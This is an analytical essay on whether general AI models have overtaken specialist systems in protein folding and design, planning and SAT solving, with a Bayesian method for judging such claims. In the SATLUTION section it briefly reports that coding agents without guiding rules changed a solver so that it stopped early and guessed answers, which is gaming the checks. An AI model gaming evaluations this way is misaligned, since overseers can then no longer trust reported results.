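CASP17 gave no sign that general models had caught up with specialists at predicting protein structures. Yet by late 2026 many people on Twitter were saying that general models were overtaking AlphaFold, and some were predicting the death of specialised protein models, as Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, recounts. The excitement followed announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it ran together three claims:

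- A general model can work out how a protein folds from physics, chemistry and geometry.
- A general model has absorbed so much protein data in training that it is now a protein model as well.
- A general model can operate the specialised programs that protein scientists already use.

Any one of these could be true without the others, and they would justify different forecasts.

### Folding without a protein network

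Dream-Folding-Bench tests protein folding most directly. Zheng gave 12 coding agents a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom in targets from the 2024 round of CASP, without using AlphaFold or any other neural network. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases and 24.1 when it could not. The leading server in the 2024 round averaged 87.6 on single proteins.

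The average of 56.9 combines two different results. On targets with a close template among the known structures, the agents scored close to AlphaFold 3. Where the search found no template, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. A program with a good template can line up the two sequences, copy the positions of the matching parts and model only the differences. Without a template, it needs another way to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 3 learned how to do this from the Protein Data Bank, but the agents apparently could not write a method for it in the time they had.

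These predictions were not blind, because the experimental structures were public before the models came out. The low scores without databases suggest that this made little difference, since a model that had memorised the structures should have scored much higher than 24.

Zheng also found that the agents had no good way of choosing between two of their own attempts. Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, estimates the energy of a structure, which tends to be low in real proteins. But picking the attempt with the lower energy, according to Rosetta or a traditional force field, was barely better than picking at random. An agent can check code by running test cases and a mathematical proof by running Lean. The best check on a predicted structure is the confidence estimate of a trained network like AlphaFold, which the rules excluded. So the agents could not use the cycle of trying,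 checking and revising that works well in programming and mathematics, and more attempts would probably have helped little.

Ouyang mentions a benchmark in which leading general models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. Those methods did very badly without a template, so beating them is much easier than beating AlphaFold.

### A test for training on protein sequences

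Fable 5.2 could have outperformed the other agents because it programs better or because it knows more about proteins. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tests for protein knowledge using 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) that almost nobody writes about. They belong to 167 families of unknown function, none with a solved structure or more than three papers about it. Well-known proteins are unsuitable for this test. For example, most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein because it appears in so many papers.

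The test works as follows:

1. Tu cuts each protein at five points and gives the model the part before the cut.
2. The model writes the next ten amino acids, and Tu scores the first one.
3. Tu repeats the test on a shuffled copy of the same protein, which has the same amino acids in a random order.
4. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much the model knows about the order of amino acids in real proteins.

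Shuffling matters because a model can score around 10% by always guessing a common amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. Tu kept the models' reasoning at its lowest setting, so long deliberation about chemistry is unlikely to explain the result.

| Model | Kind | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
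| ProGen3-3B | Protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| ESM C 600M | Protein language model | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest of five GPT models | General | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, higher of two Gemini models | General | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 0.9 |

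Seven other models with public weights scored between 0 and 1.9. Fable 5.2 beat all nine protein language models in the comparison. The ESM models were at a disadvantage because they normally see the amino acids on both sides of a gap, but ESM-2 reached only 34.6 even when Tu showed it both sides.

This overtaking is limited, because Tu tested only specialised models that anyone can download. The largest had 10 billion weights, probably far fewer than Fable 5.2. ProGen3's developers have not released its largest versions, which might do better.

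### Family size and new proteins

Tu infers from the behaviour of Anthropic's recent models that they were trained on protein sequences in bulk, and the evidence for this is strong. A model that learns from sequences should do best on the families with the most sequences. To test this, Tu added 90 smaller families, so that family sizes ranged from 20 proteins to more than 10,000. The latest Claude models and the protein language models both did better on larger families.

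The other explanations do not predict this pattern. There is no obvious reason why a model that reasoned from chemistry would do better on a protein with ten thousand relatives than on one with fifty. A model that learned about proteins from scientific papers should do better on families with more papers, but Claude could predict proteins even in families with no papers. Larger families might be more predictable, but then GPT and Gemini should also have done better on them, and they stayed near zero.

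A general rise in capability does not explain the scores either. GPT-6.2 Astra is about as good as Fable 5.2 across a broad range of work, yet it scored 1.1 on this test. In Anthropic's series, Opus 4.6 scored 0.9 and Opus 4.7 scored 8.9. A change in the training data would explain both Astra's low score and the jump between the two Opus models.

The main test could not rule out simple memorisation. It excluded proteins with a known relative sharing 90% or more of their amino acids, but a model could still have partly memorised a relative that shared 85%. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen therefore tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no earlier relative sharing even half of their amino acids. The latest Claude models could still predict them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that Claude, like a protein language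 model, has learned patterns that apply to new proteins. This generalisation is within the domain of proteins and came from protein data.

Learning about protein sequences evidently isn't enough to make a model able to fold proteins. Even ESMFold needs a second network to turn what its protein language model has learned into a structure. Fable 5.2 seems to have learned at least as much about sequences as the open protein language models, but it still folded proteins badly without databases.

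### Proteins designed with reasoning and code

The GPT models showed no sign of bulk training on sequences, which makes their results at protein design more interesting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. OpenAI tested them on 14 kinds of task. One was to design a small protein that attaches to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to search for shapes and amino acids that would support that fit, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

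A company called Onava made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibody fragments) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The two antibody tasks were easier because the model started from an antibody that already worked. The new small proteins are the better test of design from scratch, and their results were uneven. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes against the target IL-17A but only one against TrkA.

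GPT-6.2 also had a lot of help from specialised models in that experiment. It designed the three-dimensional shapes, but they then chose the amino-acid sequences and decided which candidates were worth testing. Even with this help, its success rate of 10.9% was below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, as 凤凰网 points out. The comparison is rough because different laboratories ran the two experiments, but it gives no evidence that GPT-6.2 had overtaken specialised models.

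OpenAI bases its claim that general models have overtaken specialised ones on computer benchmarks. In MotifBench, models design a new protein around a fixed fragment. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7% of designs and the specialised model RFdiffusion on 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. On designing proteins with a specified overall fold, an OpenAI model scored 18.9% and the specialised model Proteina scored 17.1%. The gap was largest in docking, the task of predicting how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein, where GPT-6.2 got 93% right and the specialised model DiffDock-L got 50%.

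Two of the rival explanations apply to these scores. OpenAI warns that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. Docking is an obvious candidate if the test used complexes that are already public. The comparison was also somewhat dated, since RFdiffusion first appeared in 2022 and protein designers now use a later version, RFdiffusion3.

The evidence that the models reason comes mainly from their written working. OpenAI says cautiously that the models' reasoning and code "suggest they draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge", as quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). The code is better evidence than the prose because the program actually produces the shape. But Tu's test would not detect every kind of domain training. OpenAI could have trained its models on known structures or on thousands of design problems without teaching them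 to continue an obscure bacterial sequence.

OpenAI also reports that its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. A model may be able to design a protein without being able to predict how one folds, because a designer can choose a simple shape, such as a bundle of straight helices, and many different designs will work. A predictor has to find the particular shape that evolution produced, however irregular. People can write rules for building simple shapes and turn them into code, but nobody has managed to do this for natural proteins in general.

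### Recall and reasoning

Ouyang tested the claim about reasoning several months before the debate took off, by checking whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold a protein the way a human expert could. Ouyang used stricter controls than the public demonstrations had, and monitored the model's reasoning for signs that it was remembering an answer. Ouyang concluded in a post that the models fold proteins by recall.

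That conclusion agrees with Dream-Folding-Bench, where accuracy fell sharply without templates. Monitoring can miss cases where a model recalls a structure without mentioning it, but this would lead an observer to underestimate recall. The bigger weakness is that Ouyang's test covers only one model, which predates both Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 results, so it can't show that the later models do the same.

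Specialised models can also rely on recall. Researchers have changed up to 40% of the amino acids in a protein, including changes meant to destabilise it, and found that AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original structure. Its predictions would have changed if it had learned the physics of folding. AlphaFold 3 is still far more accurate than any coding agent on proteins without templates, so a predictor evidently doesn't need to reason about chemistry to be useful. The difference between recall and reasoning may not matter much to a biologist who wants a structure, but it matters to someone forecasting AI progress because recall works only where somebody has already collected the answers.

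### Claude as an operator of specialist tools

Anthropic's best-known protein result does not depend on Claude knowing how to fold anything. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, describes how two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed binders. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as most antibody cancer drugs do. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets by running programs that are free for anyone to use. A typical campaign with such programs goes roughly like this:

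1. The designer picks a patch on the surface of the target.
2. A program such as RFdiffusion3 generates protein shapes that would fit against that patch.
3. A second program, such as ProteinMPNN, proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into each shape.
4. A structure predictor folds each sequence together with the target and scores how well the result matches the plan.
5. The designer discards the poor candidates and sends the best to a laboratory.

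Claude did the designer's work and also installed and ran the software. The laboratory company Adaptyv then tested the designs without knowing which Claude model had made each one. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) attached to their targets. None of the designs for one target, MBP, attached. A sixteenth target was excluded because its molecules apparently stuck to one another and spoiled the measurements.

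Adaptyv had previously run public competitions on some of the same targets, so Claude's designs can be compared with people's. On the target TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 38.3% of similar designs in the competition. Claude's best binder was stronger than the winner's in five of six competitions, the exception being the one on the Nipah virus. Its best binder for the enzyme 15-PGDH bound about fifty times more tightly than the best earlier one.

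Adaptyv sells testing to protein designers and worked with Anthropic on the project, so it has some interest in a favourable result. But the measurements come from instruments, and Adaptyv's conclusion is fairly modest. It says Claude matched or surpassed experts at "orchestrating openly available design tools", and Anthropic uses much the same description.

### Who deserves the credit

Two critics accept the laboratory results but dispute what people have inferred from them. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the specialised models did the scientific work and Claude coordinated them. Horsman also points out that the prompt includes guidance on which tools to use and when, which scores to trust, how to divide the computation and what tends to go wrong. Horsman estimates that perhaps a couple of thousand people in the world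 could have written it.

The prompt runs to 16,000 words. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, compares it to a PhD thesis on protein design and asks how Claude could have beaten human experts who had the same tools. Wilke considers four explanations:

- Anthropic may have spent more on computation. Wilke rejects this, because leading groups seem to use similar amounts.
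- Better tools may have come out since the competitions took place.
- The targets are well known, so Claude could have looked up what had worked on them before.
- Claude may have been lucky in its choice of tools and settings.

The point about well-known targets applies less to two of them. Vonk (2026) writes in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab, against 14 of 15 targets* that these two came from competitions so recent that they are very unlikely to have been in the training data. Claude could still have copied a general method that had worked on other proteins.

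In a second post, two days after the first, Wilke attributed the result to the newer tools, particularly ESMFold2, Biohub's new specialised predictor. The protein designer Brandon Frenz had reviewed Claude's procedure and concluded that the main difference from earlier work was the use of ESMFold2 to score the candidates. The prompt had told Claude to use ESMFold2, so Claude did not discover the program's advantages for itself. Frenz also thinks that Claude used about a hundred times more computation than it needed, and that a person could get binders of similar quality for less than $200.

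This explanation is plausible. Biohub released ESMFold2 in May 2026, so many of the human competitors probably did not have it. The explanation still needs a direct test, such as repeating the campaign with an older predictor in the scoring step, or giving Claude the same tools with a one-page prompt. Frenz is also building a commercial platform for protein design, so he has a reason to prefer using tools directly to using an expensive agent. Anthropic largely agrees with the critics about cost, though. Its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the limit at $10,000 of computation per target, more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford, and describes how Claude has since made much of the software faster.

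The achievement is still notable. Someone who had never designed a protein could use Anthropic's published prompt to run a competent campaign, which Horsman regards as the most important part. The binders are only a first step towards a drug. Researchers would still have to find out whether each one avoids binding to other molecules, stays stable, has the intended effect in living cells and is safe.

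### Three different forecasts

If general models could work out folding from physics and chemistry, forecasters should shorten their timelines considerably, because the same ability ought to work in fields with little data, which make up most of science and most of the economy. The evidence that general models can do this is still thin. The GPT-6 designs are the best evidence so far, but they depended on specialised models in the most important laboratory experiment, and no general model has predicted unfamiliar structures well without help. RNA would be a good test, because so few RNA structures are known that a model could gain little from recall. If a general model beat the specialised ones on new RNA targets in a blind test, the result would be hard to explain except as reasoning from physics and chemistry.

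The evidence that general models absorbed protein data in training is much stronger, at least for Claude, and it supports a narrower change in forecasts. Public databases contain hundreds of millions of protein sequences, and a company can add them to a training run without designing a new architecture. On Tu's test, a general language model trained in this way did better than networks built for proteins, which is some evidence for Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Similar gains could follow quickly in other sciences with large public archives, such as genomics, but the method offers little where no archive exists. The rise from 0.9 points to 45.1 within a few model generations probably reflects a decision about what to put in the training data. That decision won't help with unrelated work such as processing insurance claims, so forecasters should be careful about extending the trend.

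General models may have their earliest economic effect by operating specialist tools. Adaptyv estimates that a design project that would once have taken a whole laboratory a year now takes a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars. If general models can do this in any field with good software, much expertise that is now scarce will become cheap. But the quality of the results will depend on the specialised programs. If Frenz is right about ESMFold2, much of Claude's success came from one such program. Forecasters who expect this use of tools to matter should therefore count progress in specialised systems as part of the case for transformative AI, and ask how many fields have comparable software and a laboratory that can check the answers.

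Prompt length is also worth tracking. An agent that needs 16,000 words of instructions from an expert can make existing knowledge more widely available, but each new field will need its own expert to write the instructions. If a later model gets the same results from a one-paragraph prompt, and chooses the right predictor without being told, it will also have replaced some of the expert's judgement.

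## General models that write specialised solvers

Claude designed its protein binders by running programs that people had written. General models can also write specialised programs themselves, as OpenAI's system did when it won AtCoder's heuristic final. The general model then builds the specialised solver instead of competing with it. In automated planning, one research team has both asked general models for plans and had them write code for a planner to use.

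### A small planning task

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with rules about when each is possible and what it changes. Suppose a truck in Paris has to take a parcel from Lyon to Lille, and the only roads connect Paris to those two cities. The shortest plan has five actions: drive to Lyon, load the parcel, drive to Paris, drive to Lille, and unload the parcel.

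This task has only 12 possible situations, since the truck can be in any of three cities and the parcel can be in any of those cities or in the truck. With 10 trucks, 10 parcels and 20 cities, there are about 6,000 trillion trillion. A planner therefore needs a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain. For one truck and one parcel, a simple heuristic adds the number of roads from the truck to the parcel, the number from the parcel to its destination, and two for loading and unloading. At the start, it gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Driving to Lyon would lower the estimate to 4 and driving to Lille would raise it to 6, so the planner explores Lyon first.

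That heuristic is useful only for deliveries. LAMA, a widely used planner, derives its own heuristics from the formal description of any planning task. One of them looks for facts that must become true in every plan, such as the parcel being in the truck. LAMA is thus a solver specialised for planning, but not for deliveries.

### Language models against planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared general models with the planner LAMA and two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The study used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including deliveries, stacking blocks and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The models had no tools and had to write out every action. A separate program checked the plans, and valid plans of any length counted.

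In a second version of the test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. This does not affect the planners, which use only the logical structure of a task.

| System | Kind | Solved, original names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 233 | 203 |
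| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | General model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | General model | 20 | 0 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the original tasks but lost a quarter of its score when the names were scrambled, so it had relied considerably on their meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. It outscored the best planner on the original tasks and came within three tasks of it on the scrambled ones.

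Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over the three planners depends on which domains were tested. The model beat all three planners in four domains and lost to all three in the other four. For example, it solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

The tasks were new, but the domains are old and public. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the domains after the scrambling, apparently from their structure. Recognition probably doesn't explain its score, though, because it lost a net seven tasks in those four domains and another seven in the rest.

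The planners still need far less computing hardware than DeepSeek-R1, which requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. They ran on one processor core with eight gigabytes of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. Conventional planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

### Writing the heuristic instead of the plan

Gemini often solved the block-stacking tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Some of these tasks had hundreds of blocks, and the model had to write out each move without a mistake. A programmer could write the same strategy in a few lines of code that would work for any number of blocks.

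Corrêa and colleagues have also developed this second approach, in which a language model writes heuristics in Python. They presented it in 2025 as a challenge to the state of the art in planning. The model writes a function like the delivery estimate above, and an ordinary search program uses the function to find plans. One heuristic can serve every task in a domain, so the expensive model doesn't have to work on each task. A bad heuristic slows the search but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the search program applies only legal actions.

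Planning experts have long been able to write such heuristics by hand, but they had to write new ones for every domain. If a general model can write them, a planner can have specialised knowledge of deliveries, lifts or factories without anyone specialising in those subjects. The most detailed evidence about how well general models write solvers comes from a different problem, SAT.

### Evolving a SAT solver

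A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and a solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers translate questions about chip designs, software and cryptography into such formulas, some of which have millions of variables.

SAT solvers have competed almost every year since 2002. In the main track, each solver has 5,000 seconds per formula, and the ranking uses the average time, with an unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds. NVIDIA's SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe, used language-model agents to improve the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. Each round went as follows:

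1. One Claude model studied the code and earlier results and planned a change. A second Claude model made the change, which could affect any of hundreds of files.
2. The system compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
3. It then ran the solver on harder formulas with known answers, and checked every solution and every proof that no solution existed.
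4. If the solver passed, 800 computers ran it on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour.
5. The agents received the results and used them to plan the next round. They also updated their own rules, for instance by forbidding a kind of change that had failed.

After 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the solvers on the formulas from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used. The best version solved 347, while the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331. These figures come from NVIDIA's own runs, in which both official entries did slightly better than they had in the competition. The improvement therefore carried over to new formulas, although these were of the kinds the competition normally uses.

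People wrote the starting code, and Yu and colleagues built the evaluation software and wrote the first set of rules, which explained basic SAT techniques and banned certain shortcuts. In a trial of 20 rounds without those rules, seven versions failed and eight became significantly worse. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution. The full run also produced failures, but the checks removed them before they could affect later versions.

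Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as designed by humans. That is doubtful for the first-place solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, because *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that its developers had also used language models to improve an existing solver. The runner-up may therefore be the fairer comparison, and SATLUTION beat it by 16 formulas.

### A separate solver for each kind of formula

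SATLUTION produced one solver for all formulas, whereas Green and colleagues had agents write a separate solver for each kind of formula. They sorted the field's public test problems into 189 families, each with a common origin, such as a puzzle or a verification tool. For each family, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, write a solver from scratch using 80% of the formulas, and they kept the other 20% for testing. On average, a solver took an hour and a half to write and cost $37, so all 189 cost about $7,000.

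Each new solver was compared with the fastest of four past competition winners on the same family of problems. The new solvers were at least as good on 64% of families. On average they were five times as fast, including the time to check their answers, and on 14% of families they were at least a hundred times as fast.

One family of formulas shows how such large gains are possible. The formulas describe placing rooks on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Nine rooks cannot fit on a board with eight rows, because each rook needs its own row. A conventional solver works from a long list of logical conditions that does not identify the rooks or rows, so it may have to rule out a vast number of arrangements. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure in those conditions and can settle the question by counting the rows.

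Each solver works on new formulas from the same family but not on other families, so a rook solver is useless for checking a chip design. But the same general model wrote all 189 solvers, much as The Duck wrote Python for each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3. In Chollet's terms, the solvers have narrow skills, while the $37 and the hour and a half roughly measure how efficiently the model acquires a new one. This measure overstates the model's efficiency because it leaves out everything the model learned in training, including decades of published work on SAT and probably many of the test formulas.

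Writing a new solver also makes sense only for some users. A company that checks similar chip designs every night could quickly recover the $37 cost, but someone with a single formula would do better to run an existing solver.

### AI entries in the 2026 competition

The 2026 SAT Competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which could not win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The regular winners are therefore weak evidence of how good the AI entries were. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a Karlsruhe research group that competed, names satsuma-iter+kissat as the winner of the main track, with 276 formulas solved. The group's own solver, Mallob, won the parallel track with 300.

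Green and colleagues also entered, with a general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred early versions of their specialised solvers. They report that it "won the SAT track". The competition ranks solvers separately on formulas that have a solution, usually called "SAT", and on formulas that don't. Given the rules on prizes, the win was presumably in the SAT ranking within an AI category.

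An exemption for some combined solvers may have helped them. The SAT Competition bars entries that merely bundle solvers by different groups, but its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* exempts entries whose authors wrote every part. Few teams could have written a hundred solvers by hand, but a team using agents can do so for thousands of dollars.

*LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the same kind of ranking among parallel AI solvers. It also reports that an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best non-AI solver to receive an award. That condition would make the win much more impressive, but the article is promotional and the competition's description of the categories doesn't include it. AI-written solvers clearly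 won awards in 2026, but it is less clear whether any would have beaten satsuma-iter+kissat or Mallob over all the formulas.

### Redesigning a protein-folding model

A SAT solver can be tested in an hour, and its answers are either right or wrong. Neural networks are harder for agents to improve, because each new version must be trained before anyone can tell whether it is better. *AgentFold* (2026), from researchers at Hunan University and elsewhere, describes agents that redesigned ESMFold, Meta's protein structure predictor.

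The agents worked on a much smaller version of ESMFold. It kept only one of the 48 blocks in the part that processes pairs of amino acids, and it was trained on only 1,000 protein chains. The agents proposed changes to the code, fixed errors, trained each new version and recorded the results. They tried about 80 versions, which took about 5,000 GPU hours.

The main measure was lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction and the real structure. The best version raised lDDT from 0.232 to 0.285, but measures of the protein's overall shape hardly changed. This version made modest changes to the network, adding an adjustable signal for which amino acids to relate to each other and a control on how far the network moved the backbone at each step.

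About half of the improvement did not depend on the agents' search strategy. When Codex proposed changes independently, without a record of earlier attempts, its best version scored 0.265. The best score was 0.260 when the system chose its next steps at random but still had language models write the code.

The score of 0.285 is probably a little too high, because the agents used the same test proteins to choose among versions. In repeated training runs, the new design averaged 0.274 and the original 0.238. The new design also scored higher when the network had eight blocks, at 0.355 against 0.321. But going from one block to eight raised the original design's score by 0.083, more than twice the gain from the agents' redesign, as Sutton would have expected. *AgentFold* describes transfer to stronger folding systems as unverified, and these results do not suggest that the agents have improved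 on AlphaFold 3 or ESMFold2.

In a more practical task, Anthropic had Claude speed up working protein-design software whose scientific content was already in place. Speed is easy to measure, and engineers can check a faster version by comparing its output with the original's. A faster structure predictor lets a laboratory test more candidate designs for the same money, though its predictions are no more accurate.

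### Refinement and invention

A table of records lists the solver but not who wrote it. If the fastest solver for a task handles only rooks, a forecaster might count it as a success for specialisation. It is also evidence of general capability if a general model wrote it in an afternoon and did the same for 188 other problems. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many different solvers one model can write and how much expert help it needs for each.

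A sceptic can reply that the agents mostly refine what people already designed. SATLUTION began with five strong solvers and improved fastest in the first five to ten rounds, partly by combining their strengths. AgentFold added small adjustments to an existing network. Even the solvers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from scratch could draw on sixty years of published techniques, and counting rows is not a new idea in mathematics.

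The objection is largely correct about SATLUTION and AgentFold, but agents are now doing more of the design. Green and colleagues mention earlier systems that let a language model change at most nine heuristics in a simplified solver. SATLUTION's agents could edit the entire program, and a year later GPT-5.6 Sol started without an existing program. People who enter the competition also rely heavily on refinement. The main-track winner in 2026 combined Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in formulas, with the existing solver Kissat. Since refinement by people can be enough to win, refinement by a model should have some value too.

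For forecasting, the objection matters most in fields with little existing work to refine. SAT researchers have published their code, test problems and results for decades, but an agent working on, say, software for scheduling hospital staff might find much less to build on. Answers also need to be easy to check. Green and colleagues use an operating system as a contrasting case, because agents might be able to write a specialised one but nobody would have a way to check that it was correct.

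## When an overtaking shows a rise in general capability

A general model may overtake a specialised solver because it has become better at many kinds of work, or for a reason confined to that one test. The result alone rarely shows which explanation is correct. A forecaster can estimate how likely the result would have been under each explanation, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each explanation is.

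### The test as a likelihood ratio

Let G be the claim that the new model has improved generally, including on tasks its developers did not work on. Let O be the claim that it has not, so that a win must have another cause, such as domain training or extra computation. Let R be the result, and write P(R | G) for the probability of R if G is true. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | R) = P(R | G) · P(G) / P(R)

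P(O | R) = P(R | O) · P(O) / P(R)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(R), and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(R | G) / P(R | O)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. An overtaking is evidence of a rise in general capability only to the extent that it was more likely with such a rise than without one.

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a general rise, or 20%, and gives an overtaking a probability of 0.6 if there was a general rise and 0.3 if it had another cause. The overtaking then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Next, the forecaster runs a controlled test that a model would pass with probability 0.8 after a general rise and 0.1 otherwise. A pass multiplies the odds by 8, to 4 to 1, or 80%. The probabilities of failing are 0.2 and 0.9, so a failure cuts the odds to 1 to 9, or 10%. Either test result therefore changes the odds much more than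 the overtaking did.

These inputs are judgements, so people will differ on them. Someone who started at 50% would be at 67% after the overtaking and 94% after a pass. The two forecasters still hold different probabilities, but they agree on how strong the evidence is.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know which claim is true, and often they aren't. If the developer trained heavily on contest problems and both tests consist of contest problems, a model that won the first for that reason will probably pass the second too. If the probability of a pass given another cause is therefore 0.6 instead of 0.1, the ratio drops from 8 to 1.3, and the forecaster ends at 40% instead of 80%. For the same reason, ten wins on similar tests may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

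### The cases side by side

The table lists the facts about each case that bear on the two probabilities. "Unknown" usually means that the developer has not published the information.

| Case | Same weights across tasks | Domain training data | Harness | Tools | Computation relative to the specialist | Blind test | Unrelated tasks improved too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero over Stockfish, chess | No | Self-play games | Tree search | None | No neutral comparison | Live games | No |
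| o3 over o1-ioi, olympiad programming | Yes | Probably a lot | Chose 50 of 1,024 programs | Ran its own code | Fewer samples, more training | No | Software repair, a related task |
| GPT-5 over cvc5, formal synthesis | Yes | Unknown | One attempt | None reported | More | No | Not measured |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over planners | Yes | Unknown | None | None | Probably far more | New tasks, old domains | Not measured |
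| Claude Opus 5 level with contest systems, 2026 maths olympiad | Yes | Unknown | None | None | Unknown | New problems | Yes, ARC-AGI-3 |
| GPT-6 Astra over purpose-built agents, ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Unknown | Adapter that keeps its reasoning | Unclear | Far more | Hidden games | Yes, modestly |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over public protein language models, sequences | Yes | Almost certainly, in bulk | None | None | Probably more | Partly | Yes, but see below |
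| Claude over human competitors, protein binders | Yes | Unknown | 16,000-word prompt | Specialist protein software | Disputed | Laboratory tests | Not measured |
| Coding agents behind AlphaFold 3, protein structures | Yes | Sequences, for Claude | Coding agent | Databases | Fixed time limit | No | Yes, without an overtaking |

Claude Opus 5's olympiad score comes closest to clearly showing a rise in general capability, because the problems were new and the model worked alone. The model also scored about twenty times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The main uncertainty is how much mathematics Anthropic trained it on. Its olympiad score also only matched those of the specialised systems, rather than overtaking them.

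Claude Fable 5.2's win over the protein language models is poor evidence of a general rise in capability, because the comparably capable GPT-6.2 Astra could barely do the task. Claude Fable 5.2 also worked without tools or a harness, so testing a model that way evidently cannot rule out domain data in its training, and that column has the most unknowns.

### Controls that separate the explanations

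"Another cause" covers several explanations, and most controls can detect only some of them. Suppose that, if there was no general rise, the win came from contamination with probability 0.25 and from domain training with probability 0.75. A contaminated model would pass a test on new problems with probability 0.1, but a model with heavy domain training would pass with probability 0.8. The probability of a pass given another cause is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.625. If a generally improved model also passes with probability 0.8, a pass raises the forecaster's probability of a general rise from 33% to only 39%.

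Testers can still test the general model on problems newer than its training cutoff, such as those of the 2026 olympiads, which it cannot have memorised. The new problems may be harder than the old ones, so it helps to give both sets to the specialised solver too. If the general model scores 20 points lower on the new problems and the specialised solver 5 points lower, about 15 points of the general model's old score seem to come from memorisation.

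Scrambling or renaming the parts of a problem tests whether a model depends on familiar wording, as GPT-5 did in automated planning. But a large drop in performance doesn't prove memorisation, because familiar words also carry useful information. The word "truck" indicates that something can be loaded and driven, and people would also plan deliveries less well without it.

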